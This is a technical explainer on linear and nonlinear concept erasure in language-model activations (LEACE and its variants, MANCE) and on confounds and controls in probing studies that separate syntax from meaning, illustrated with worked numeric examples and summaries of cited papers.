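*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a vector's group if and only if all the groups have the same average vector. A constant guess gives the same probabilities for every vector, such as each group's share of the data. A classifier beats it by having a lower average loss, the penalty for poor predictions that training tries to minimise.

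Equal averages are enough because, with the usual losses, a linear classifier can do no better than it would if every vector were at its group's centroid. The classifier scores each group by multiplying the vector's entries by learned weights and adding a constant, so its average score over a group of vectors equals its score for the group's centroid. These losses are convex, so the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at their average (Jensen's inequality). If all the centroids are equal, replacing each vector with its centroid would give every sentence the same scores, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

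For the converse, start from the best constant guess, which gives group i a probability equal to its share of the data, pᵢ. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for group i is

pᵢ × (global mean − centroid of group i)

If any centroid differs from the global mean, this slope is not zero. A small change in the weights then lowers the loss, so a linear classifier can beat the constant guess.

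Belrose and colleagues also derived a way to make the centroids equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), changes a vector x to

x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the global mean. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions in which the rescaled centroids differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With k groups, P picks out at most k − 1 directions. Researchers need labelled sentences to fit the formula, but they can then apply it to any sentence without knowing its group.

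### What equal averages leave behind

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If one group has the values −1 and 1 and the other has −3 and 3, both average 0, so no linear classifier can separate them perfectly. But the squares are 1 in the first group and 9 in the second, so a probe that can square its input can.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem to such probes. For every quadratic classifier to fail, the groups must also have equal covariances, which describe how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. For classifiers that use cubes or higher powers to fail, correspondingly more complicated averages must be equal too.

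Even for linear classifiers, the theorem is about loss rather than accuracy. Suppose one group has the values −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the other has 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both average 0, but a rule that assigns negative numbers to the first group and positive numbers to the second is right for six of the eight. Training with cross-entropy would not produce this rule, because its two confident mistakes would raise the loss more than its six correct answers would lower it.

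Information can also remain in a form that a linear probe can detect only among sentences that share some other property. This happened to the topic in the earlier example where two questions swapped vectors. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tests for this by training a separate probe for each value of a second label. After erasure, these probes can often still predict a property that a single linear probe can barely predict across all sentences.

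### When the removal depends on the group

LEACE applies the same formula to every vector. But to remove each sentence's own group centroid, the researcher has to know which group the sentence belongs to, and choosing the centroid by group can leave information about the group in the result.

EleutherAI, the research organisation where LEACE originated, worked out the smallest change that equalises the averages when the label of every vector is known. It calls the method Oracle LEACE. The derivation uses a regression that predicts the vector from its label. When the labels are groups, the best prediction is the group's centroid, so the formula reduces to

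x − centroid of x's group + global mean

If the two groups are the same size, this moves each vector towards the other group by half the difference between the group means. Subtracting each language's centroid, as in the multilingual BERT experiments, does the same thing except that it also shifts all sentences by the same vector.

EleutherAI warns that Oracle LEACE can increase the information available to nonlinear probes. For example, suppose each sentence is represented by a single number, either 0 or 1, which is 1 for 70% of statements and 40% of questions. If the two groups are equally large, guessing "statement" for every 1 and "question" for every 0 is right 65% of the time. Subtracting each group's average turns the statements' values into 0.3 and −0.7, and the questions' values into 0.6 and −0.4. Both groups now average 0, but each of the four values occurs in only one group, so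 a nonlinear probe can be right every time.

In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that neural networks trained from scratch on data altered in this way often extracted the erased property better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends Oracle LEACE mainly for models that are no longer being trained and so can't adapt to the traces.

Quirke and Belrose measured the same effect in image classifiers. They altered the training images so that all classes had the same average image (LEACE), or the same average and covariance (QLEACE). QLEACE applies a different transformation to each class, so it depends on the label. The table gives their results with normalised pixel values on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The score adds up the network's loss as its training set grows, so a lower score means the classes were easier to learn.

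| Network | Original images | Equal averages (LEACE) | Equal averages and covariances (QLEACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

Equalising the averages slowed learning but did not prevent it. Equalising the covariances as well slowed the two simplest networks much more, but made the task far easier for ConvNeXt V2. Both modern networks, Swin V2 and ConvNeXt V2, learned slowly at first, then their loss dropped sharply after about 16 passes through the data. They ended with a lower loss than networks trained on the original images, which Quirke and Belrose call backfiring. These experiments trained networks on altered images, not probes on a language model's activations, but the mechanism does not depend on what the vectors represent.

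In a later post, EleutherAI derived free-form LEACE, which replaces the true label with the probability of each group given the vector. The result depends only on the original vector, so it can't contain more information about the group than the original did. Those probabilities are hard to estimate when vectors have thousands of entries.

That guarantee means no information is added, but the information that was there may survive in a nonlinear form. If the original vector identifies its group almost perfectly, the estimated probabilities are nearly the same as the true label, so free-form LEACE does nearly the same thing as Oracle LEACE.

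### The trace that projection removal leaves

Projection removal leaves a particularly simple trace. In the four-sentence example, the statements are (6, 4) and (6, 2), with centroid (6, 3), and the questions are (2, 4) and (2, 2), with centroid (2, 3). The table shows what remains after removing each sentence's component along its own group's centroid.

| Sentence | After removal | Dot product with statement centroid | Dot product with question centroid |
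|---|---|---|---|
| Statement about dogs | (−0.40, 0.80) | 0 | 1.60 |
| Statement about banks | (0.40, −0.80) | 0 | −1.60 |
| Question about dogs | (−0.46, 0.31) | −1.85 | 0 |
| Question about banks | (0.46, −0.31) | 1.85 | 0 |

Both groups now average (0, 0), so a linear classifier trained on these vectors would learn nothing. But it is still easy to tell the groups apart by checking which dot product is zero. A quadratic probe can square both products and choose the group corresponding to the smaller square.

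The same thing happens with any group. Removing a centroid c from the sentences that went into it turns their average into c − c = 0 and makes each of them perpendicular to c, but usually not to the other centroids. Two equally large groups are an exception if the researcher subtracts the global mean first, because their centroids then point in opposite directions and removing either one deletes the same direction. With more groups, subtracting the global mean does not usually prevent the trace.

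### The template probe in DeepSeek-V3

This matters for the drop in template accuracy that Acevedo and colleagues found. They trained their linear classifier on the intact vectors of the syntax twins, then tested it on original sentences after removing each one's syntax centroid. That centroid was the average of the classifier's training examples for the sentence's template. They did not retrain the classifier on altered vectors.

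A simplified probe could score each of the 96 templates by the dot product of the sentence's vector with that template's centroid. After the removal, the correct template always scores exactly 0. If the twins are centred, the sum of their centroids, weighted by the number of sentences in each, is zero, so the sum of the 96 scores with the same weights is also zero. The 95 wrong templates therefore can't all score below 0. Unless they all score exactly 0, at least one scores higher than the correct template.

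This probe would be wrong every time, which is worse than guessing. Yet a rule that picked the template with a score of 0 would nearly always be right. Accuracy would fall because the probe doesn't fit the altered vectors, not because they lost information about the template.

A trained probe's weights differ from the centroids, so the real probe may not behave exactly like this. After the removal, its accuracy in the two smaller models was about 1 in 96, the level of random guessing. In DeepSeek-V3 it was about ten times that, so even the original probe could still identify some templates.

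These results show that the probe lost the cue it had learned to use, but a new probe trained on the altered vectors might still succeed. That possibility is an inference from the experiment's design, and Acevedo and colleagues did not test it. Their control, removing the centroid of a random other template, doesn't settle the question, because it would leave the correct template's score largely intact whether removing the correct centroid erased the information or only the cue.

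The simplest missing test is to remove the centroids from the twins too, train a new probe on the altered twins, and test it on the altered originals. A linear probe would probably do badly, because the removal pushes every template's average close to zero. A nonlinear probe could succeed by detecting which centroid a sentence's activation is perpendicular to, but its success would reflect the researcher's choice of centroid rather than anything the model had stored.

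A better test would treat every sentence the same way. Researchers could fit LEACE on a separate set of sentences with the same templates, then apply it to the remaining sentences without using their labels. This would remove up to 95 directions. They could then train new linear and nonlinear probes on some of the remaining sentences and test them on the rest. If the nonlinear probes succeeded, the model would have to encode the template in some way that averages miss. Their failure would be informative only with much more data, because 22 sentences per template may be too few to train a nonlinear probe.

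### When removal damages other information

Accuracy can also fall because a method removes too much. An early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for a property, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats this many times. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that INLP can destroy information researchers want to keep.

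Kumar and colleagues used a classifier that decides whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data for such classifiers, words like "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a classifier may learn to rely on these words instead of the sentences' meaning. Kumar and colleagues trained theirs on examples that either all contained negation or all lacked it, so negation could not help it predict the label. Removing negation should therefore have left its accuracy unchanged.

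When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data given to INLP, the classifier kept working. At every higher level of correlation, repeated projection reduced it to random guessing. This can happen because, as Kumar and colleagues proved, a probe may also use main-task features correlated with the property, even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages those main-task features.

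Stopping the removal early did not reliably help. One test used synthetic text with a correlation score of 0.8, where 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means complete correlation. At the point where the classifier's accuracy began to fall, changing the unwanted property in the text shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

General damage of this kind probably doesn't explain the DeepSeek-V3 results, because each removal took away only one direction, mismatched centroids had little effect on either probe, and removing the syntax centroid improved paraphrase recall. But without such controls, researchers can't tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from losing the intended property or from something else.

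### Stronger erasure

Newer methods try to make nonlinear probes fail while keeping other information intact. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) start from the idea that natural activations lie on a manifold, a small, structured part of the space of possible vectors. An edit that moves a vector off the manifold is more likely to damage other information.

Their method trains a nonlinear probe for the unwanted property and computes the direction of movement that would change the probe's output most for each vector. It then finds the natural activations nearest to the vector and keeps only the part of the direction along which those neighbours vary. It moves the vector along that part, by at most a set fraction of the vector's average distance to those neighbours. Every eight rounds, it trains a new probe to find any remaining information about the property.

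Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, erasing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gender or safety. After each erasure, they trained a new nonlinear probe on the altered vectors and measured how much more accurate it was than always guessing the most common label. They also checked a second property that should survive the erasure, such as profession when erasing gender.

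The table gives this excess in percentage points, averaged over the combinations of model and property (36 to 38 of the 39) in which the second property lost at most one point of accuracy. IGBP is an older method that moves vectors towards the decision boundary of a nonlinear probe.

| First method | Alone | Followed by MANCE |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 | 1.5 |
| INLP | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| IGBP | 11.5 | 1.6 |

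LEACE brought the new probe to within half a point of chance in only 5 of 38 settings. This is direct evidence that language models' activations can retain a lot of nonlinear information about a property after linear erasure.

The best version of MANCE first equalises the averages and reduces the largest differences in covariance. It left an average excess of 0.1 points across 37 settings when the researchers allowed the second property to lose up to three points. A variant that took steps of similar size without staying near the manifold left an excess of 6 to 10 points, so the restriction accounts for much of the reduction. Avitan and colleagues caution that these results come from one type of probe and do not guarantee that the property is unrecoverable.

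In a 2026 study, d_model, a group that trains AI agents for research on model internals, asked agents to invent erasure algorithms that beat existing ones under the same experimental constraints. It reports that the agents' algorithms outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes with equally precise edits.

Other methods try to match the groups' whole distributions, not only their averages. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) project vectors onto fewer dimensions, chosen to make the distributions match. The fewer dimensions they kept, the harder the property was to recover, and in some configurations probes did little better than chance.

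In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe a method that, under ideal conditions, guarantees that no probe can recover an unwanted property. They train one network to turn each activation into a code, and a second to reconstruct the activation from the code and the property's label. A penalty discourages any statistical dependence between code and label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, the code contains everything about the activation except the unwanted property.

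Training on finite data may not reach that ideal, so Simai and colleagues also tested the codes with new probes. On BERT's activations for short biographies, their method reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, close to chance, while a classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time. At a similar gender accuracy, the strongest earlier method kept profession accuracy at 61%, even though it used profession labels during erasure and their method did not.

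Their guarantee also assumes that the unwanted property is independent of everything else in the activation. In simulations, small departures from independence did little harm. But if the property is correlated with what researchers want to keep, they can predict part of it from what remains, so they can't erase it completely and preserve everything else. Grammar and meaning are correlated, as in the earlier example of modal verbs and obligations, so removing every trace of the template would also remove some of the meaning.

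## Which confounds does averaging cancel, and which does it keep?

Sentences that researchers group by one property usually share others too. A shared property is a confound if it could produce the same result as the property under study. Better erasure methods don't help, because they remove whatever distinguishes the groups, including any confounds.

Averaging cancels what varies independently within a group and keeps everything the group has in common, whether or not researchers have a name for it. If the effects of different properties add up, the rule can be written as a sum:

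centroid − global mean = sum, over all properties, of (average effect in the group − average effect in the dataset)

Subtracting the global mean from a group's centroid removes any property that is the same throughout the dataset or varies in the same way in every group. A property that is constant within a group but differs between groups remains in full.

Many properties fall between these cases. Suppose 80% of the sentences in one group are about food, compared with 20% in the whole dataset. Subtracting the global mean from the group's centroid leaves 60% (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6) of the difference between the mean activations of food sentences and other sentences. Adding more sentences with the same mix of topics makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the 60%.

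### Groups with the same tag sequence

For the sentence "We must carefully observe the rules", Acevedo and colleagues list four others with the same POS template:

- We can barely see the stars
- You could neatly arrange the items
- We should fairly distribute the tasks
- She will kindly assist the newcomers

The sentences describe largely unrelated things, such as seeing stars and distributing tasks, so averaging should largely cancel the effects of individual word meanings. But the centroid keeps what the sentences share. Each has six words, with an adverb ending in "-ly" in third place and a plural noun at the end. The fifth word is always "the", although the template would also allow "some" or "these". None is in the past tense, and each is about what people can, should or will do.

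Sentence length still has an effect even with a fixed number of tokens per sentence. If every word is one token, the last six tokens of a six-word sentence start at its first word, and those of a ten-word sentence start at its fifth. A hidden state depends partly on its position, so the two sets of vectors will differ even if the words are of the same types.

A template can also favour a topic. "He wrote a long letter yesterday" and "I met a famous person once" share a template, and both end with an adverb of time. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" share another, and both could come from a children's story. These examples show how a sequence of word classes can narrow what a sentence is likely to be about, but two examples can't establish a general tendency.

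The model that wrote the sentences may also differ between groups. Gemini wrote the syntax twins for a quarter of the original sentences and ChatGPT wrote the rest, in batches of 100 or 200. If the batches followed the order of the templates, some syntax centroids would reflect Gemini's style and others ChatGPT's.

The centroid may miss part of the syntax, because a template doesn't determine which words in a sentence belong together. "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same tags as "I liked the twist in the plot", but "with a spoon" describes the eating, while "in the plot" describes the twist. If a group contains both kinds of sentence equally, averaging cancels the difference between them. If it contains only one kind, the centroid includes that structure, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the tags.

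Acevedo and colleagues give this pair of sentences themselves. They checked examples of every template and found that each tends to have a single structure. They also argue that their design requires only that different templates have different structures. But different templates don't always have different structures, because the tags distinguish singular from plural. "We can barely see the star" and "We can barely see the stars" have different templates but the same parse.

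### Groups of translations

Averaging over translations cancels most of what is specific to one language, such as its word forms and script. The sentence about rules becomes "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas" in Spanish and "Kurallara dikkatle uymalıyız" in Turkish. The words differ, and the Turkish sentence puts the rules first and the verb last.

Averaging keeps what the six languages have in common, but this is the same in every semantic centroid, so it can't identify a particular sentence. Acevedo and colleagues subtract the mean of the English originals from these centroids, according to the formula in their appendix, so each centroid still contains the average difference between the other languages and English. This probably lowers the measured share of meaning slightly, because the centroid points partly in a direction unrelated to the sentence.

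Other properties can differ from one sentence to the next and survive translation:

- **Names and numerals.** A name like "Paris" keeps its spelling in several languages, so the centroid would contain the spelling as well as the meaning. Acevedo and colleagues asked for sentences without proper nouns, which avoids most of this problem, but did not exclude numerals.
- **Cognates.** Spanish "observar" and Italian "osservare" resemble "observe", and "reglas", "regole" and German "Regeln" resemble "rules". The paraphrase in this example also contains "rules", so removing the centroid could reduce similarity partly by removing traces of a shared word form.
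- **Length and register.** Long sentences tend to have long translations, and formal ones formal translations.
- **Clause order.** A translator who keeps "because it rained" at the start of a sentence in every language preserves part of its syntax. This matters less for sentences of six to ten words, which seldom have several clauses.

Averaging can also preserve the translator's habits. If a model interprets an ambiguous English word the same way in every language, the centroid contains that interpretation. Acevedo and colleagues reduced this risk by using several models, with Gemini and ChatGPT for most languages and DeepSeek 3.1 for Chinese. DeepSeek 3.1 is a later version of the model under study, so the studied model may predict the Chinese sentences unusually well. Speakers of each language checked at least 50 translations for accuracy and fluency, but this wouldn't reveal a habit the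 translation models share if the results are still accurate and fluent.

### What the usual controls rule out

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Similarity between any two sets of sentences, however paired | Everything that true partners share |
| Mismatched centroids | Damage that removing any centroid would cause | Every confound particular to the group |
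| Held-out sentences in the centroid | Removal of a sentence's own content | Whatever the held-out sentences share with it |
| Low word overlap | Most effects of repeated words | Length, tense, topic, some function words |
| Untrained model | Effects of the input words, their positions and the network's design | Misleading associations learned in training |
| Length-matched groups | Length | Function words, tense, topic, type of last word |
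| Nonsense words | Meanings of content words and most topics | Length, function words, word endings |
| Crossed design (every structure with every meaning) | Either crossed property as an explanation for the other | Anything the design doesn't cross |

Acevedo and colleagues used the first four of these controls in their similarity experiments, but did not report matching groups for length.

A mismatched centroid has about the same norm as the matching one and contains similar noise and any component common to all groups. If the matching centroid has a larger effect, the difference must come from something particular to the group. The comparison can't identify what that is, because switching to another template's centroid changes the syntax, sentence length, function words and topic together.

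The existing data could help separate length from the other confounds. The 96 templates have five possible lengths, so if templates were spread evenly across them, a randomly chosen other template would have the same length about one time in five. Researchers could compare mismatched centroids from templates of the same length with those from templates of other lengths. The table gives invented results for this comparison.

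| Centroid removed | Drop in similarity |
|---|---|
| Matching template | 0.40 |
| Other template, same length | 0.30 |
| Other template, different length | 0.10 |

The ordinary control would mix the last two rows and show a drop of about 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14. The matching template's effect would then seem to be 0.26 larger than the control's, but it is only 0.10 larger than that of other templates of the same length. The same-length comparison would be somewhat too strict, since those templates may also have more similar syntax.

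### What a probe can get from words alone

Researchers who train syntax probes have studied these confounds for longer than those who build centroids. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's success comes from memorising words. They studied ELMo, an older language model, using probes that predicted each word's part of speech.

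Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 tags as the real task. "Dog" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appears. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising individual words. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

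They also compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained network given the same starting word vectors. The table gives accuracies for linear probes that predict tags and for a similarly simple probe that finds the word each word depends on.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 79.9% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 89.7% |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 84.5% |

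The untrained network did almost as well as ELMo on tags, so a high tag score is little evidence that a model has learned syntax. The gap was much larger on dependencies, up to 10 points. This suggests running the similarity test for centroids on an untrained model too. If syntax twins were nearly as similar in that model, most of the similarity would come from the words and their positions.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to using selectivity to choose probes, because selectivity penalises memorisation, and people also learn words by memorising them. The objection is reasonable when testing whether information is present at all, but memorised words remain a confound when testing whether a model represents grammar separately from words.

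A better control for the template probe in DeepSeek-V3 would be a classifier that receives only the sentence's length and the positions of words like "the" and "of". The probe's training and test sentences share few content words, so memorising those words wouldn't help much.

### Nonsense words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested whether probes for sentence structure rely on meaning. They trained probes on ordinary sentences to predict how many steps apart two words are in the dependency tree. They then replaced many words in the test sentences with invented ones that kept the grammatical endings, such as "povicated" for "enjoyed", which left the correct trees unchanged.

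One probe, scored by the percentage of links it placed correctly, lost an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With BERT, it still beat a probe that used fixed word vectors and positions by 20.4 points. Another probe, scored by how well its predicted distances correlated with the true ones, did worse. With GPT-2, it scored 0.580 on the invented words, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

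Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also built a baseline that uses only the number of words in a sentence. For each length, it predicts the tree made of the links that occur most often in training sentences of that length. BERT beat this baseline by 0.078 on ordinary sentences and by 0.037 on sentences with invented words. Sentence length thus predicts a surprising amount of structure, partly because short sentences have few possible trees. A five-word sentence has only 125 if the links have no labels or directions.

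Invented words are an imperfect control because the models have never seen them, so a lower score might reflect unfamiliarity rather than the loss of meaning. They also tend to split into more tokens than common words. In *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, Chervenak instead used real words in absurd combinations. For example, "The chef baked the tastiest pizza" becomes "The desk considered the sincerest airplane".

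On 500 absurd sentences made of real words, the share of links that a probe on BERT placed correctly fell from 0.764 to 0.524. On 68 sentences whose structure two human raters judged unchanged, it fell from 0.782 to 0.566. Unfamiliar words therefore can't be the whole explanation for the earlier fall with invented words. The fall was larger with real words, perhaps because absurd sentences can mislead a probe, but the two studies used different texts and probes.

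Neither study shows that the models lack syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a probe trained on ordinary text may have learned to use meaning even if the vectors also contain purely syntactic information. They suggest training probes on invented words too, but this would require more such words than they had.

Averaging already cancels most individual word meanings in a syntax centroid, so absurd sentences are useful mainly for controlling topic. Caucheteux and colleagues did something similar with random words, although their phrases matched the originals in length.

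### Distance between words

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained syntactic probes on ordinary text, using activations from Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They then measured how often the probes linked a subject to its verb in 80,000 sentences built to separate properties that usually occur together.

Adverbs between the subject and verb vary the distance between them without adding nouns, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked the verb to the nearby "cat", and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones.

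In ordinary text, accuracy also fell as words got deeper in the tree, and at depth 10 the probes did no better than raw distances between activations. But when one clause sits inside another, as in "The mouse that the cat chases moves", the inner subject and verb are deeper than the outer pair and closer together. The probes did better on the inner pairs, so the distance between the words had a stronger effect than their depth. Word predictability had little effect.

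Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probes learned this bias from their training text, where most linked words are neighbours. They also say that the models may represent long links imperfectly, or in a way that a linear probe can't read. On ordinary text, the probes still found links far better than raw distances did, so they detected more than how close the words were.

### Syntax tied to a subject area

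Even a perfectly balanced dataset can't remove a confound that the model itself adds, such as a learned association between a template and a subject area. The confound would affect every sentence in the group, so averaging would keep it.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* shows that models can learn such associations. The experimenters trained versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples in which each type of fact had its own template. For example, one template always linked a place to its country, and another linked a work to its genre. They then tested the models on the same facts, using either the usual template or one from another type of fact. The table gives accuracy for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

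| Wording | Usual template | Template from another type of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same tags | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy fell by more than half when the template came from another type of fact. With the usual template, the model was as accurate with antonyms as with synonyms, so its answers depended little on the prompt's meaning.

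However, random words with the same tags scored only 0.13, so the tag sequence was not enough without a fairly normal sentence. Paraphrasing changed the structure and lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.50, which suggests that some of the association was with wording. In the two smaller models, accuracy on paraphrases fell by only 0.09 and 0.12.

The evidence from models without this special training is weaker. On a tweet-sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 0.69 for templates that counted as familiar and 0.36 for the others. But a template counted as familiar for a given input if the model had already answered correctly with the original wording. Replacing a few words with synonyms often doesn't change whether the answer is correct, so a gap would appear even without any link between syntax and subject. The experimenters also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these templates.

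All these tests measured answers, not activations. Researchers could test whether syntax centroids encode subject area by training a probe for subject area on ordinary sentences and applying it to the centroids.

### Predicting activations from several properties at once

Most probes predict a property from activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues did the reverse in *Beyond Decodability* (May 2026), predicting activations from many properties at once. They then left out one set of properties at a time and measured how much more of the variation in the activations went unexplained. If syntax mattered only because it correlates with words, leaving out syntax while keeping the words would not increase the unexplained variation.

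Words and syntax are considerably correlated. A linear classifier identified a word's part of speech from its fixed word vector alone 62.8% of the time, and the type of its dependency link 41.7% of the time. Yet leaving out either syntax or words made the predictions worse, both in BERT and in models of speech, and leaving out words made the larger difference.

This is good evidence that the activations contain more than fixed word vectors can explain. It is weaker evidence about syntax, because the syntactic properties included word position and sentence length, which could account for some of the apparent contribution of syntax. A simple extension would be to test these two separately from part of speech and tree depth.

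The size of each property's contribution also depends on how many numbers describe that property. Shen and colleagues used 100 numbers for each word. In a speech model, cutting these to 25 reduced the contribution of words to 57% of its original size, and cutting them to 10 reduced it to 29%. Shen and colleagues also caution that their method finds statistical associations and can't show causation.

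The same regression could test how much a template explains beyond sentence length, but not how much length explains beyond the template, because all sentences with the same template have the same length. Separating the two fully requires sentences in which structure and length vary independently.

### A design that separates syntax from length

The following design, which borrows the idea of adding adverbs from Diego-Simón and colleagues, crosses two structures with two lengths.

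| | Seven words | Ten words |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse did the calling | The nurse that called the boy left | Then very suddenly the nurse that called the boy left |
| The boy did the calling | The nurse that the boy called left | Then very suddenly the nurse that the boy called left |

Researchers would fill each cell with several hundred sentences, using many nouns, verbs and opening adverbs. Every set of words would appear in all four cells, and each pair of nouns in both orders. At each length, the two structures would then have exactly the same words, including function words, and the same last word.

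Subtracting one structure's centroid from the other's at the same sentence length gives a difference that length can't affect. Subtracting the seven-word centroid from the ten-word one within each structure gives the difference due to length. Suppose the two structures differ by 2 in one entry of the activation vector and the two lengths differ by 4 in another. Comparing seven-word sentences of one structure with ten-word sentences of the other gives (2, 4), and syntax accounts for only 20% (4/20) of that vector's squared norm. Comparing the structures at equal lengths gives (2, 0), which contains only the difference in syntax.

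The main test would train a probe to tell the structures apart in seven-word sentences, then apply it to ten-word sentences with new nouns and verbs. Length can't help the probe, because both structures have the same length within each set. The absolute position of the verb "called" can't help either. It is the fourth or sixth word in the short sentences and the seventh or ninth in the long ones, so a probe with a cutoff at the fifth word would give the same answer for every long sentence.

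A removal test would delete the structure direction from the sentences in every cell and train new linear probes for structure and length, then repeat this with the length direction. If the model stores the two properties separately, each removal should damage only the probe for the removed property. If removing length also damages the structure probe, the two properties overlap even in balanced data.

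The extra words remain a weakness because they make the long sentences open with adverbs as well as making them longer. A second version could put the adverbs after "left" instead. An effect that appeared in both versions would more likely come from length.

The design also can't separate a sentence's parse from its sequence of part-of-speech tags, because "that" comes before a verb in one structure and before a determiner in the other. Sentences like those about the mango and the twist would avoid this problem, because they have the same tags and the same length. But in those sentences the meanings of the words determine what the final phrase describes, so researchers couldn't vary syntax and meaning independently.

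## When does one average vector misrepresent its group?

Even in a group without confounds, an average can describe the sentences badly, because it gives only the centre of their vectors and not how they are arranged around it.

### Clusters, rings and wide groups

Suppose half of a group's sentences have the vector (3, 1) and the other half have (−3, 1). The centroid is (0, 1), which is 3 away from every sentence and has a cosine of only 0.32 with each. Subtracting it leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so most of each vector remains. A POS template that allows two parses could form such a group if the model's vectors for the two parses are far apart.

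Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found examples in Meta's Llama-2 models, using simple true and false statements. In the smallest, 7-billion-parameter model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements each separated into true and false, but in opposite directions. If the two separations were exactly opposite and equally large, averaging over both kinds of statement would make the true and false means identical. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

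A group can also lie along a ring. Suppose a model gave sentences about winter, spring, summer and autumn the vectors (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3). Their centroid is (0, 0), so subtracting it changes nothing, and projection removal is impossible because the centroid has no direction. Without autumn, the other three vectors lie along a curve, but their centroid, (0, 1), is not on it.

In other groups, the spread within the group is larger than the distance to the next group. Suppose two groups have averages of 1 and −1 on some measurement, and both have a bell-shaped distribution. If both standard deviations are 0.5, a cutoff at 0 sorts 98% of sentences correctly. If both are 4, the same cutoff sorts only 60% correctly, so you can infer little about any one sentence from the averages, even though they haven't changed.

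A centroid far from every sentence is a sign of clusters or a ring in two dimensions, but not in the thousands of dimensions of a language model's activations. If a vector's 4,096 entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a typical vector is about √4,096 = 64 away from the mean, even in a single round cloud.

### The mean difference and the best separating direction

The difference in means is often not the direction that best separates two groups. Logistic regression finds a separating direction by training weights to predict the group. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) calculates one from the two centroids, μ₁ and μ₂, and the covariance matrix Σ within the groups:

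direction = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which sentences of the same group vary widely. If all entries vary equally and independently, LDA gives the same direction as the difference in means.

The methods disagree when entries are correlated. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to a vector and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while formal style adds (2, 2) and informal style adds (−2, −2).

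| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The difference in means is (2, 0), which is the effect of truth, but no cutoff on the first number classifies more than three of the four statements correctly. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. Logistic regression therefore finds the direction (1, −1), and LDA finds nearly the same one if the vectors also contain a little random noise.

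The separating direction, (1, −1), is worse for changing a false statement to a true one. Adding the effect of truth, (2, 0), to the false formal statement gives (3, 2), the true formal one. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1), which is also classified as true, but this combines the effect of truth with a shift towards informal style, (−1, −1).

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes how multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the activations gives the pattern that the probe detects. For LDA, that pattern is the difference in means.

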